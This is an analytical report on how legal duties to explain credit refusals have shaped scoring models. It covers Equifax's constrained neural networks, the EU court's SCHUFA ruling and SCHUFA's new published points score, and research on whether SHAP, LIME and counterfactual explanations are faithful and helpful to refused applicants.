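Another solution is to prevent the model from letting an increase in the same input raise the score in some cases and lower it in others. This is called a monotonic constraint, and the credit bureau Equifax applies it to neural networks in a scoring method it sells as NeuroDecision. A neural network passes its inputs through one or more hidden layers of small calculations, called nodes, and combines the results into a score. Each node can mix several inputs, so without the constraint, more card use can lower the score through one node and raise it through another.

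An Equifax patent, *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs* (Jordan, Turner and McBurnett, 2021), describes a way to prevent this. The system first checks how each input relates to the outcome, for example whether past borrowers with more missed payments defaulted more often. It then builds a network and measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. If increasing an input raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others, the system changes the number of nodes, the number of hidden layers or the set of inputs, and tests again. When every input passes, it calculates the score and each input's impact on it, and attaches an adverse action code to each input.

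Changing the nodes can help ensure that more card use always moves the score in the same direction. In a network with one hidden layer, let *w* be the weight that a node gives to card use and *v* the weight that the score gives to that node. Each node passes its total through a rising curve with slope *g′*. A small increase in card use then changes the score in proportion to the sum of *v* × *w* × *g′* over all the nodes. Because *g′* is always positive, if *v* × *w* is negative for every node, more card use can only lower the score. If the sign differs between nodes, the direction depends on the slopes, which vary with the rest of the applicant's data. A network with fewer nodes has fewer opportunities for the signs to conflict.

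With the directions fixed, the best value of each input is at a known end of its range, much like the maximum in the points table. The lender can compare the applicant with that value, and will never give "credit use too high" as a reason when low card use was what hurt the score. Inputs can still interact, however. A late payment can lower the score more for a heavy card user, so the network guarantees the direction of each reason, but its size, and therefore its rank, can still be disputed to some extent.

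The patent is fairly direct evidence that the duty influenced a design. Its abstract lists both predicting the outcome and generating adverse action codes as uses of the network. Equifax filed the earliest application behind the patent in March 2015, seven years before the consumer bureau's first circular on complex algorithms, so the older statutory duty is the only plausible legal cause. But Jordan and colleagues cite research on monotonic neural networks from the early 1990s, so the law did not give rise to the technique itself.

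A patent does not show how many lenders use an invention or how well it predicts. Equifax describes its networks as accurate, but it sells them, and a patent office does not test credit scores against real defaults.

### What lenders do in practice

FinRegLab, which has studied machine learning in lending for several years, provides the best accounts of lenders' practice. Its *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) draws on interviews and on three working groups with more than 75 experts, including lenders, technology companies and consumer advocates. It reports that lenders were already using machine-learning models to decide hundreds of thousands of applications from consumers and small businesses every week, so the duty to give reasons did not keep machine learning out of American lending.

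The 2026 framework came out of discussions among banks that the OCC had brought together, and it mostly reflects large banks that build their own models. It describes methods in detail but does not give the number of banks that use each one. The participants also had some interest in presenting their practices as responsible. The framework is better evidence that a practice exists than that it is common.

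FinRegLab found that most lenders both restrict the model and apply post-hoc tools to it, but the mix varies widely. Some have a policy of keeping their models very simple. Others try several restrictions during development and measure how each affects accuracy and the explanations. They may limit the depth of decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, or the number of inputs that can feed a hidden calculation. They may also require monotonic relationships and allow exceptions only where the pattern is strong and makes intuitive sense.

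Several of these choices are clearly linked to the notice. Some lenders rule out relationships that change direction, to make the reasons simpler to write. Some split one input into two so that the notice can distinguish too few credit lines from too many. Some avoid compound inputs such as the ratio of debt to income. If that ratio caused a refusal, the applicant would not know whether her debts were too high or her income too low, and she might have to correct errors in two places. All of these choices change the model's calculation as well as the paperwork.

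Other adjustments change the notice but not the model. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four most harmful inputs all measure late card payments, on bank cards and store cards, over 30 and 90 days. A notice listing those four inputs would give the same reason four times. If the lender groups related inputs and adds up their Shapley values, late payments come first with 0.7, followed by high credit utilization with 0.2, and by unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy with 0.1 each. The applicant learns three more reasons for her refusal, and her score doesn't change. A lender can also abuse this technique by making a group so broad that it hides what the model used.

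In early attempts to comply, a few companies built a second, simpler model that imitated the one used for lending decisions, and took the reasons from the imitation. The applicant would have received reasons from a model that had not decided her case. According to FinRegLab, practitioners now widely accept that such explanations are not accurate enough for a notice.

As a side effect of the duty, some lenders also monitor how often each reason code appears. A sudden shift can mean that a different kind of customer is applying or that the model has started to behave differently.

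### What the European Central Bank found at 13 banks

European banks have no duty identical to the American one, so they offer a rough comparison. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, summarises workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. These banks mainly used models based on decision trees for both tasks, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None allowed a model to keep learning on its own after deployment.

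Most of the banks used explanation tools to monitor their models, although they did not agree on what explainability means. A few seemed unable to explain fully how some of their models reached a result. The supervisors warn against generalising from so small a sample. They also selected the banks for their existing use of AI, so the sample cannot show how many European banks still rely on older methods.

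The split between fraud and credit could reflect differences between the tasks as well as explanation duties. Banks use neural networks, the less transparent technique, mostly for fraud, and they have to account for a refused loan more fully than for a fraud alert. But fraud detection also has to find patterns in a fast stream of transactions, which suits neural networks, whereas a loan application is closer to a single row in a spreadsheet.

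### Was it the duty or something else?

The popularity of decision trees is weak evidence that the law changed which models lenders use. On data arranged in rows and columns, models that combine many trees often predict as well as neural networks or better, and they usually take less effort to train, so a lender that cared only about accuracy could easily choose them. The 13 European banks chose them for fraud as well as for credit, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to explain refusals easily. These models can also be complex. XGBoost, a widely used program for building them, can add up the results of thousands of trees, which no loan officer could follow by hand.

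Bank capital rules might also encourage banks to keep familiar models. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and larger EU banks can calculate the amount with their own models if the supervisor approves. They must then give those models' ratings an essential role in their lending decisions, so they have good reason to stay close to what the supervisor has approved. This may well explain the choices of some of the 13 European banks. It explains less about the United States, where only the largest banks have calculated capital for loans this way, and it cannot explain why Equifax, which is not a bank, constrained its neural networks.

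Model-risk supervision is the strongest rival explanation for lenders' use of understandable models. From 2011, American bank regulators expected banks to have independent staff check whether each important model was conceptually sound, stable and suited to its purpose. These reviewers ask developers to justify complex models, and some banks require developers to build a simpler model for comparison. These practices would favour understandable models even if lenders didn't have to give customers reasons.

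Comparing banks with other lenders helps separate the effect of the duty to give reasons from that of the model-risk guidance, because the duty applies to both groups and the guidance covers only banks. If the duty kept models small, both groups should have small models. FinRegLab reports that banks tend to favour models with fewer inputs, while nonbank lenders may be more likely to use thousands. It also reports that banks worry about models that fit old data too closely and about the cost of checking every input. This suggests that supervision and ordinary caution limit the size of banks' models more than the duty does. The comparison is rough, since nonbank lenders also differ in their customers and data, and FinRegLab gives no figures.

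The ban on self-learning probably has little to do with notices either. American banks also retrain their lending models offline and check each new version before using it. A model that changed after every loan would be harder to check in every respect, including its reason codes. The European banks said they ruled out self-learning to keep their models stable and auditable.

The evidence that the duty changed lenders' models is stronger where a restriction has no obvious use apart from the notice. A risk manager gains little from splitting an input so that a customer can learn whether she had too few or too many credit lines, or from dropping the debt-to-income ratio to simplify the wording. The evidence is somewhat weaker for monotonic constraints, because reviewers also like models that behave intuitively, but Equifax expressly tied its version to adverse action codes.

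Recent changes in supervision could provide a better test. In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies had replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrawn 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The duty to give reasons stayed in place. If banks' lending models now become much more complex, supervision probably held them back. If the constraints remain, the duty becomes a more likely explanation, although habit could have the same result for some years.

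### Logistic regression and the cost of simpler models

Many lenders have not moved to machine learning. According to FinRegLab, logistic regression is still widely used for American lending decisions. It gives each input a fixed weight, so lenders can derive reason codes from it almost as easily as from a points table. SCHUFA's new score in Germany also uses points that people can add up.

The method may have survived because explanation duties favour simple models, but inertia could also explain it. Lenders and examiners have known the method for decades, and changing it means new tools, new staff and another round of checks. FinRegLab also notes that familiarity can make the older models look more transparent than they are. For example, a developer may choose one of several similar measures of a customer's card limits without clearly recording why they dropped the others.

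In principle, simpler models can predict risk less accurately. Developers of logistic regression models usually avoid inputs that overlap heavily, even if these would help predict risk for particular groups. They can build separate formulas for different groups of customers, but usually build fewer than a dozen, whereas a machine-learning program can explore hundreds of variations. A monotonic constraint can also lose information. If both very low and very high credit use signal risk, a model that can capture only one of these patterns will be inaccurate for some people at the other end. The lender can sometimes recover part of the lost information by adding an input that captures the other pattern.

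FinRegLab warns about monotonic constraints but doesn't quantify how much they reduce accuracy. To measure this, a lender would have to train the same model with and without the constraint and compare the two versions' predictions for later borrowers. The difference would depend on the data. Where risk does rise steadily with an input, the constraint should barely reduce accuracy and may even stop the model from learning accidental patterns. Some lenders run such comparisons during development, but the results describe their own customers and they have little reason to publish them.

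## What changed after the EU's top court ruled on credit scores?

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, used to draw on about 250 possible pieces of data for its scores and kept their weights secret. In March 2026 it introduced a score with twelve criteria and published points that anyone can add up. Just over two years earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a SCHUFA score could be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment probably contributed to the new score, but SCHUFA had begun to become more transparent before then. When the new score came out, most of SCHUFA's clients were still using the old ones.

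### A refused loan of €5,000

In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank, a German consumer lender, for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, using a scorecard specific to TeamBank's EasyCredit loans. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, TeamBank classed this score as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

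She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. German case law supported SCHUFA at the time, because the Federal Court of Justice's 2014 judgment protected the formula, weights and comparison groups (Blasek, 2025).

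Hesse's data protection authority, which supervises SCHUFA, rejected her complaint in June 2020. She sued the authority in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice in October 2021 whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

### How a score can be a decision

In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court went through the three conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the third condition, a significant effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

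The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have that duty, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so the applicant could ask both firms and get an explanation from neither. The judgment puts the duty on the firm that calculates the score.

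The ruling also means that Article 22 prohibits such scores unless an exception applies. Germany had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was a valid exception because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to them.

The test is weak because its result depends on what the lender does. The same score can be a prohibited decision if one bank uses it as a cut-off, but lawful preparation if another reads it alongside payslips. The think tank cep criticised the judgment because a credit bureau can't control whether its business is legal. It also pointed out that the Court had not explained how to prove that a score was not decisive.

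A parallel ruling the same day left much less room for interpretation. German credit bureaus' code of conduct let them keep records of a discharge from debt after insolvency for three years, while the public register deletes them after six months. The Court held that bureaus may not keep these records longer than the register does, according to the CJEU press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). SCHUFA now follows the six-month limit.

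### The first response

After the ruling, SCHUFA board member Ole Schröder said that the company had spent months preparing with its clients, and that the large majority of them could keep using its scores without changing their processes. SCHUFA also said the score was usually "not solely decisive" for a contract, according to Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology site.

That claim is weaker than the company needed, because a lender can draw strongly on a score and still consider other factors. TeamBank also argued that the score was only one factor, alongside income and existing debts, but the Wiesbaden court later held that Article 22 applied.

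PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal analysis for the payments industry, says a lender can show that a score was not decisive by not automatically refusing applicants with low scores and by recording which other criteria it considered and how much weight each had. The lender may also add documented human involvement. Consumer credit law makes this easier because it already requires lenders to consider factors such as income, although it is less clear how strictly this applies to very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

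A lender could keep such records and still let the score determine the outcome. Suppose a bank's own assessment awards up to 40 points for the SCHUFA score and up to 60 for income and existing debts. If the pass mark is 65, an applicant who gets no points for her score will fail even with all 60 of the other points. The share of low-scoring applicants who still get a loan would be better evidence, but only the lender can calculate it.

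### German courts on proof

Lower courts mostly sided with the applicants. In May 2024, the Leipzig Regional Court held that an abstract risk of a score having a decisive influence was enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and passing on the claimant's score. The Bamberg Regional Court issued a similar ban in March 2025 and awarded €1,000 in damages. The following month, the Bayreuth Regional Court presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. It awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments.

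In Bremen, a man said his SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that the regional court awarded him €1,000 and held that SCHUFA may not use an automated score that has a negative legal effect on the person.

Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg were stricter with claimants. In July 2025, the Munich court held that a claimant must show concretely that a company's decision in their own case rested wholly or largely on the score (OLG München, 2025). This is difficult for a refused customer because the evidence is in the company's files.

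The woman refused by TeamBank won her case in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after she asked for an explanation. The court ordered Hesse's data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose the enforcement measures. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used, rank them by influence, and explain why they help predict repayment. It must also explain how different data would have changed her score and why her score of 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal.

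On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments by a Dresden court, which must now rehear the cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The Dresden court had required SCHUFA to disclose its weights almost regardless of what had happened to the person. Under the new rulings, people are entitled to the fuller explanation only if the score affected a contract. But if a company refuses someone shortly after receiving the score, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal.

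In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption because refused applicants no longer need a bank's internal papers, but objects that people must now suffer a disadvantage before they can find out how the calculation works. The objection is reasonable, since a right that begins with the refusal doesn't help someone who wants to correct an error before applying for a mortgage. The objection matters less for the new score, because SCHUFA publishes the points.

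### The score of March 2026

SCHUFA announced the new score in April 2025 and launched it for consumers on 17 March 2026. It replaces six industry scores and the "basic score" that consumers saw but companies did not receive. The new score runs from 100 to 999. For the older industry scores, SCHUFA describes only the types of data it uses, such as payment defaults and the number and duration of loans.

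The Local (2025) lists the twelve criteria, which include missed payments, recent applications for credit, how long a person has had their bank contracts and current address, several facts about loans, and whether an identity check exists. Income and savings are not among them.

The table shows how the points work for an invented applicant who paid off a default a year ago and moved house six months ago, but whose record is otherwise as good as possible. It covers seven of the twelve criteria, with points from SCHUFA's pages on payment defaults, the current address, account and card inquiries, other inquiries, credit cards, bank contracts and instalment loans.

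| Criterion | Her situation | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | Paid one off a year ago | 135 | 264 | 129 |
| Current address | Moved six months ago | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Account and card inquiries, past 12 months | None | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| Inquiries outside banking, past 12 months | One | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Oldest credit card | 15 years | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Oldest bank contract | 20 years | 69 | 69 | 0 |
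| Instalment loan | Repaid in full | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | | 520 | 743 | 223 |

The other five criteria are worth up to 256 points. If she gets all of them, her score is 776, the lowest in the top class (776 to 999, according to Expatica). She loses the most points for the old default, followed by the move. She can also see that she will gain 17 points two years after paying off the default, and another 112 when SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years. If she had not yet paid the debt, SCHUFA would not calculate a score and would tell companies about the default.

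The points also show how much each criterion counts. Someone who has just moved and just opened a first bank contract and credit card gets no points on three criteria, 244 fewer than a person with the maximum on all three. Someone who has just paid off a default loses 164 points. SCHUFA defends the address criterion by saying that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to have payment difficulties.

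SCHUFA also changed how it counts applications. Previously, it counted each inquiry and each resulting contract separately, so a customer who compared several offers could lose points several times. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that inquiries within 28 days now count as one, and that an inquiry and the contract it leads to count as a single event.

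### Accuracy and use

SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults well and that its clients' tests confirmed this, but this is the company's own assessment of its product. It also says that 83 per cent of people stay in the same class, 9 per cent move up and 8 per cent move down, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those shares apply to all the roughly 68 million people in its records, more than five million moved down.

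These figures measure how similar the two scores are, not how accurate they are. To compare accuracy, someone would have to check both scores against later defaults. Lenders also set their own thresholds, so a change of class doesn't show whether anyone gained or lost a loan.

When the new score came out in March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to it, including eight of its 100 largest clients. SCHUFA expected about half of all clients, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using it by the end of 2026. About two-thirds of its largest clients had agreed to switch eventually, according to a Handelsblatt report republished by BIIA, a trade body. Banks generally need approval from their supervisors before switching, and SCHUFA will provide the old scores until the end of 2028.

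A customer may therefore see a score of 776 points in her free SCHUFA account and apply to a bank that still receives an old percentage score. SCHUFA says that people and companies see the same score for the first time, but this is true only for companies that have switched to the new score. Where companies have not switched, the duty to explain individual scores still matters, as do the limits that the Federal Court of Justice placed on it.

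### What consumers complained about

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, an analysis of cases that people had brought to advice centres between March and May. Some reported that their scores had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. Others had asked SCHUFA for reasons and received only general information, or no reply. When one man wanted to correct SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, SCHUFA required an official certificate that he had to pay for.

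The federation selected especially striking cases, which it says can't show how common such problems are. The cases also come from the first weeks after the change, when many people were comparing two scores that SCHUFA says are not comparable.

The complaints about unanswered questions are the most serious, because published points are little use to someone who can't find out which data SCHUFA holds or get an error corrected. Other people disagreed with the score itself, and could argue against it because they knew what counted. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts objected to his 695 points, but savings are not a criterion. Another complained that he lost points for switching providers, and a 22-year-old complained that he lost them for being young. Many people may never make such arguments, since a survey reported in *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) found that most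 Germans had never looked up their score.

### Why SCHUFA changed

SCHUFA began moving towards openness before the judgment. Tanja Birkholz started the change soon after becoming chief executive around 2020, after years of criticism from consumer advocates. In early 2022 SCHUFA published nearly all the information that goes into its score, and a few months later it introduced a score simulator. SCHUFA attributes its new score to changes in consumer behaviour since 2016, such as more small loans and comparison websites, and to people's wish to control their data, and does not mention the Court.

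The timing is still consistent with legal pressure. The Wiesbaden court had referred the case in October 2021, so by early 2022 SCHUFA knew that the Court of Justice would rule on its scores. At that point it published mainly a list of inputs. It did not announce that it would publish the points until April 2025, 16 months after the judgment. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on explanations came less than two months before that announcement, probably too late to have prompted the new model, and the Wiesbaden order came after the announcement.

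SCHUFA also sounded less calm when it addressed politicians. In its lobbying paper *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen* (2025), it wrote that the 2023 judgment had created legal uncertainty and that Germany's old scoring provision was no longer usable. It urged parliament to revive a bill that had lapsed at the end of the previous parliament and would have given automated scoring a new legal basis. The industry association Bitkom (2026) warned that a later draft could make predictions worse by excluding whole categories of relevant data.

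Germany's new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. It gives bureaus a statutory basis for scores that the court had ruled were prohibited in principle, and sets conditions on transparency and the use of data. The provision is too recent to have shown any effects, but SCHUFA had reason to prepare because it had known for about two years that such rules were likely.

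None of the rulings required SCHUFA to reduce its model to twelve criteria. The Wiesbaden court expressly let it keep complex methods, as long as it explained individual results. The law could still plausibly have influenced the model, because a points table makes those explanations much easier to give. But the same law applies to other credit bureaus, and Huertas advises lenders to take extra care with those that have not made comparable reforms. The judgment alone was evidently not enough to change them. SCHUFA had stronger reasons to act because it was the bureau in the case, it faced lawsuits across Germany, and its management already wanted to be more open.

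## Can an explanation meet the legal duty and still mislead?

An explanation can be accurate, specific and lawful and still mislead an applicant about why the lender refused her or what she should do next. Lenders with complex models usually rely on post-hoc explanations. Three methods are common, and each requires choices that the law mostly leaves to the lender.

### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

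Shapley values explain an applicant's score by comparing it with a reference score. Software replaces the applicant's values with a reference person's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of replacement. With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP, the most popular software package for this, only estimates the average. It usually compares the applicant with a group of people instead of one person.

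The result depends on who is in that group. Suppose a lender's score is 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is years in the current job and *b* is years of credit record. An applicant with 10 years of each scores 50, and the lender refuses her because the pass mark is 60. The table compares her with two customers who passed.

| Reference customer | Reference score | Applicant's shortfall on *a* | Applicant's shortfall on *b* | Main reason |
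|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years in job, 12-year record | 76 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Time in job |
| 12 years in job, 20-year record | 84 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 10 = 30 | Credit record |

Both calculations are correct. One letter would say that she had not been in her job long enough, and the other that her credit record was too short. Since US guidance allows different comparisons, a lender could probably defend either letter. The lender need not be acting in bad faith, because it has to choose a reference to calculate the shortfalls.

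### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, builds a new surrogate for each applicant. It creates many slightly altered versions of her data and runs them through the lender's model. It then fits a simple formula, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to her real data. The formula's coefficients indicate which factors mattered most.

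A lender that explains a score by fitting a line to nearby cases has to decide how near those cases must be. In the earlier example of card use, someone who never uses her cards gets 40 points, someone who uses 20 per cent of her limit gets 90, and someone who uses 95 per cent gets 30. For an applicant who uses 10 per cent, a line fitted between 0 and 20 per cent slopes upwards, which suggests that she uses her cards too little, but a line fitted to all three points slopes downwards, which suggests that she uses them too much.

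The imitation models, or surrogates, that a few companies once used for their notices were cruder still, because one surrogate had to serve all applicants. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested this approach at the credit bureau Equifax in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. They used a logistic regression to imitate one of the bureau's constrained neural networks, with the same 30 inputs. For 95 per cent of consumers, the two models produced different reason codes or the same codes in a different order. One consumer had lost the most points in the network for debts in collection, but the surrogate put her card use first, which was not among the network's top four reasons. Equifax sells the network, so it had an interest in this result, but it is still easy to see why lenders gave up this method for refusal notices.

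### "You would have been approved if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. To produce one, software searches for values close to the applicant's own that the model would accept, and reports the difference. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

The applicant above needed 10 more points. She would have passed with five more years in her job, with three years and four months more on her credit record, or with two more years of each. All three statements are true. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the software measures distance. If it adds up the years, the smallest change is to the credit record alone. If it measures distance in a straight line, as on a map, the smallest change is about 1.5 more years in the job plus 2.3 more years on the record.

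A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the lender tells the customer that she needs five more years in her job, she may wait five years to reapply, even though her credit record will also grow and she will reach the pass mark after two. Legal experts whom State and colleagues questioned noticed a related gap. They could not tell from the explanations they saw how a change in the customer's other circumstances would affect the suggested threshold.

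### The case against post-hoc explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that these choices make the methods unsuitable for legal duties to explain. They have no objection when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. A refused loan is different, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank would prefer that she didn't. The argument has three premises:

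1. The bank chooses the explanation and has an interest in what the applicant does with it.
2. Many different explanations of the same decision are technically defensible.
3. The applicant cannot check whether the bank chose a fair one.

The conclusion is that the bank can give whichever explanation suits it, and nobody can show that it is wrong.

Bordt and colleagues support the second premise with experiments on public datasets. They applied four explanation methods to one model's result for one person, and the methods gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. On a medical dataset, two models they trained made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but the SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. A bank could therefore change its explanations by switching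 to an equally accurate model. In an invented example with two population groups, changing the reference group from one of them to the whole population moved nearly all the importance from one factor to the other.

On the third premise, Bordt and colleagues consider an outside examiner who can submit test cases to the model. The examiner could check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. But they argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

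Researchers have also shown that a firm can deliberately produce misleading explanations. A bank that chose the explanation method that causes the fewest complaints, without intending to deceive anyone, would have much the same effect.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because lenders often want refused applicants to come back once they are creditworthy, and an inaccurate notice breaks US law. Lenders also usually use one method for all refusals, so they can't easily pick the most convenient reason for each person, though they could still choose a method that rarely ranks awkward factors first. As for the third premise, a European data protection authority or court can now demand information that a firm wants to withhold as a trade secret, but the applicant still cannot check anything herself.

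The advice to ignore explanations makes sense for an examiner looking for discrimination across thousands of cases. It does not help the bank decide what to say in the explanation the law requires it to write to a refused customer.

### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

Whether many explanations are equally defensible is partly an empirical question. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested it on real credit data in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They built four models to predict whether credit card applicants would default. Two were fairly simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 inputs each. The other two, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, used 652 inputs.

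The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent as refused and randomly sampled 3,000 of these people. Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four main drivers of each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers used two indirect tests of fidelity, meaning whether the named factors relate to the refusal. First, they looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. Second, they improved the four factors and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four randomly chosen factors.

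| Model and method | Lookalikes the model accepted (lower is better) | Refused people who passed after the four changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, ranked by harm | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models: random factors | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, ranked by harm | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | 16% |
| Logistic regression: random factors | 27% | 2% |

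SHAP did best on the complex models when the tool ranked factors by how much they raised the predicted risk. Two other SHAP tools did worse. They ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, so their lists could include factors that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24 per cent of the lookalikes. LIME was hardly better than chance on the complex models, although it beat SHAP in the second test on the logistic regression.

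These results count against the claim that there is no objective reason to prefer one method to another. A lender that used LIME on a complex model could send thousands of specific, official-looking reasons that were little better than random. A regulator with access to the model could use the lookalike test to show this.

The consistency results give the critics more support. When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal, they agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four factors for a complex model and 2.4 for the logistic regression. Some of the disagreement was trivial, because one tool might name payments 30 days late and the other payments 60 days late. Grouping similar inputs by type raised agreement on the complex models to 2.25. So even with the weak tools excluded, an applicant could receive two good explanations of the same refusal that share only about half their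 reasons.

The data provider hid the names of some inputs, so the study could not test the reason codes that customers read. The companies also knew that researchers would grade their answers, which gave them an incentive to do well. The study shows that lenders that want to find relevant reasons often can, but Bordt and colleagues were worried about lenders that don't want to.

### Accurate reasons that don't help

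The factors that contributed most to a refusal may not be the ones that could reverse it. Only 13 per cent of refused people passed after the four changes suggested by the better SHAP tools.

Blattner and colleagues asked the companies directly for changes that would let each refused person qualify within a year. For the logistic regression, an average of eight changes per person got 80 per cent of them accepted. For XGBoost, the average was 62 changes, and only 36 per cent were accepted. One tool got 98 per cent accepted by the XGBoost model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person, too many for any customer to follow.

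In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public lending datasets and used SHAP to list four factors for each refusal. They then checked whether the applicant could have got the loan by changing any one of those factors, counting only changes a person can actually make (nobody can lower their age, for instance). For logistic regression, none of the four factors would have worked in 47 per cent of the explanations on one dataset, 77 per cent on another and 100 per cent on the third.

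Better explanations could have prevented only some of these failures. In the dataset that produced the 77 per cent figure, 22 per cent of refused applicants could not have got the loan whatever they changed, and another 37 per cent would have needed to change at least two factors. The figures come from simplified public data, so they do not show how common such letters are at real lenders.

One applicant was using 99 per cent of the available credit and would have been approved at 66 per cent, but not at 55 per cent. Another had a monthly income of 4,100 and would have been approved only if it had *fallen* by at least 581. A letter that named income as a reason would have been accurate, but any sensible reader would have wrongly concluded that a higher income would help. A monotonic constraint would rule out both cases.

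Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by the share of possible changes that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could cut the loans to two, one or none. The model would approve the applicant in two of those three cases, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores one, and age scores zero. This is a better basis for advice than SHAP, but it cannot replace the US notice, because it gives no ordinary explanation to people who could not get approved by changing a single factor. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles every refused applicant to reasons.

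More detail can mislead too. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal more risk when the mortgage is large. If a notice listed both the late payments and the size of the mortgage, a customer might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

### Would an interpretable model solve this?

If post-hoc explanations are unreliable, a lender could use an interpretable model, which doesn't need them. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested them where the two sides have opposing interests.

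Even with an interpretable model, someone still has to choose which reason counts as the main one, as the score of 2*a* + 3*b* shows. Cheon and colleagues also found their high failure rates with logistic regression, which is interpretable. The applicant would need to see the formula to choose her own comparison. She can see it with SCHUFA's new points, but few lenders publish their formulas.

The loss in accuracy depends on how simple the model has to be. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, the logistic regression rated a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for XGBoost. The gap is partly due to the number of inputs, since XGBoost had 652 and the logistic regression had 44.

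Companies in the study also submitted six models of their own, including an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints and a model that used only 20 inputs and a method meant to be transparent. The published results do not identify the models, but the least accurate of the six scored 84 per cent. The constrained model and the 20-input model were therefore less than three percentage points behind the best model and more accurate than the logistic regression. For a large lender, three points could still mean many more bad loans or unnecessary refusals.

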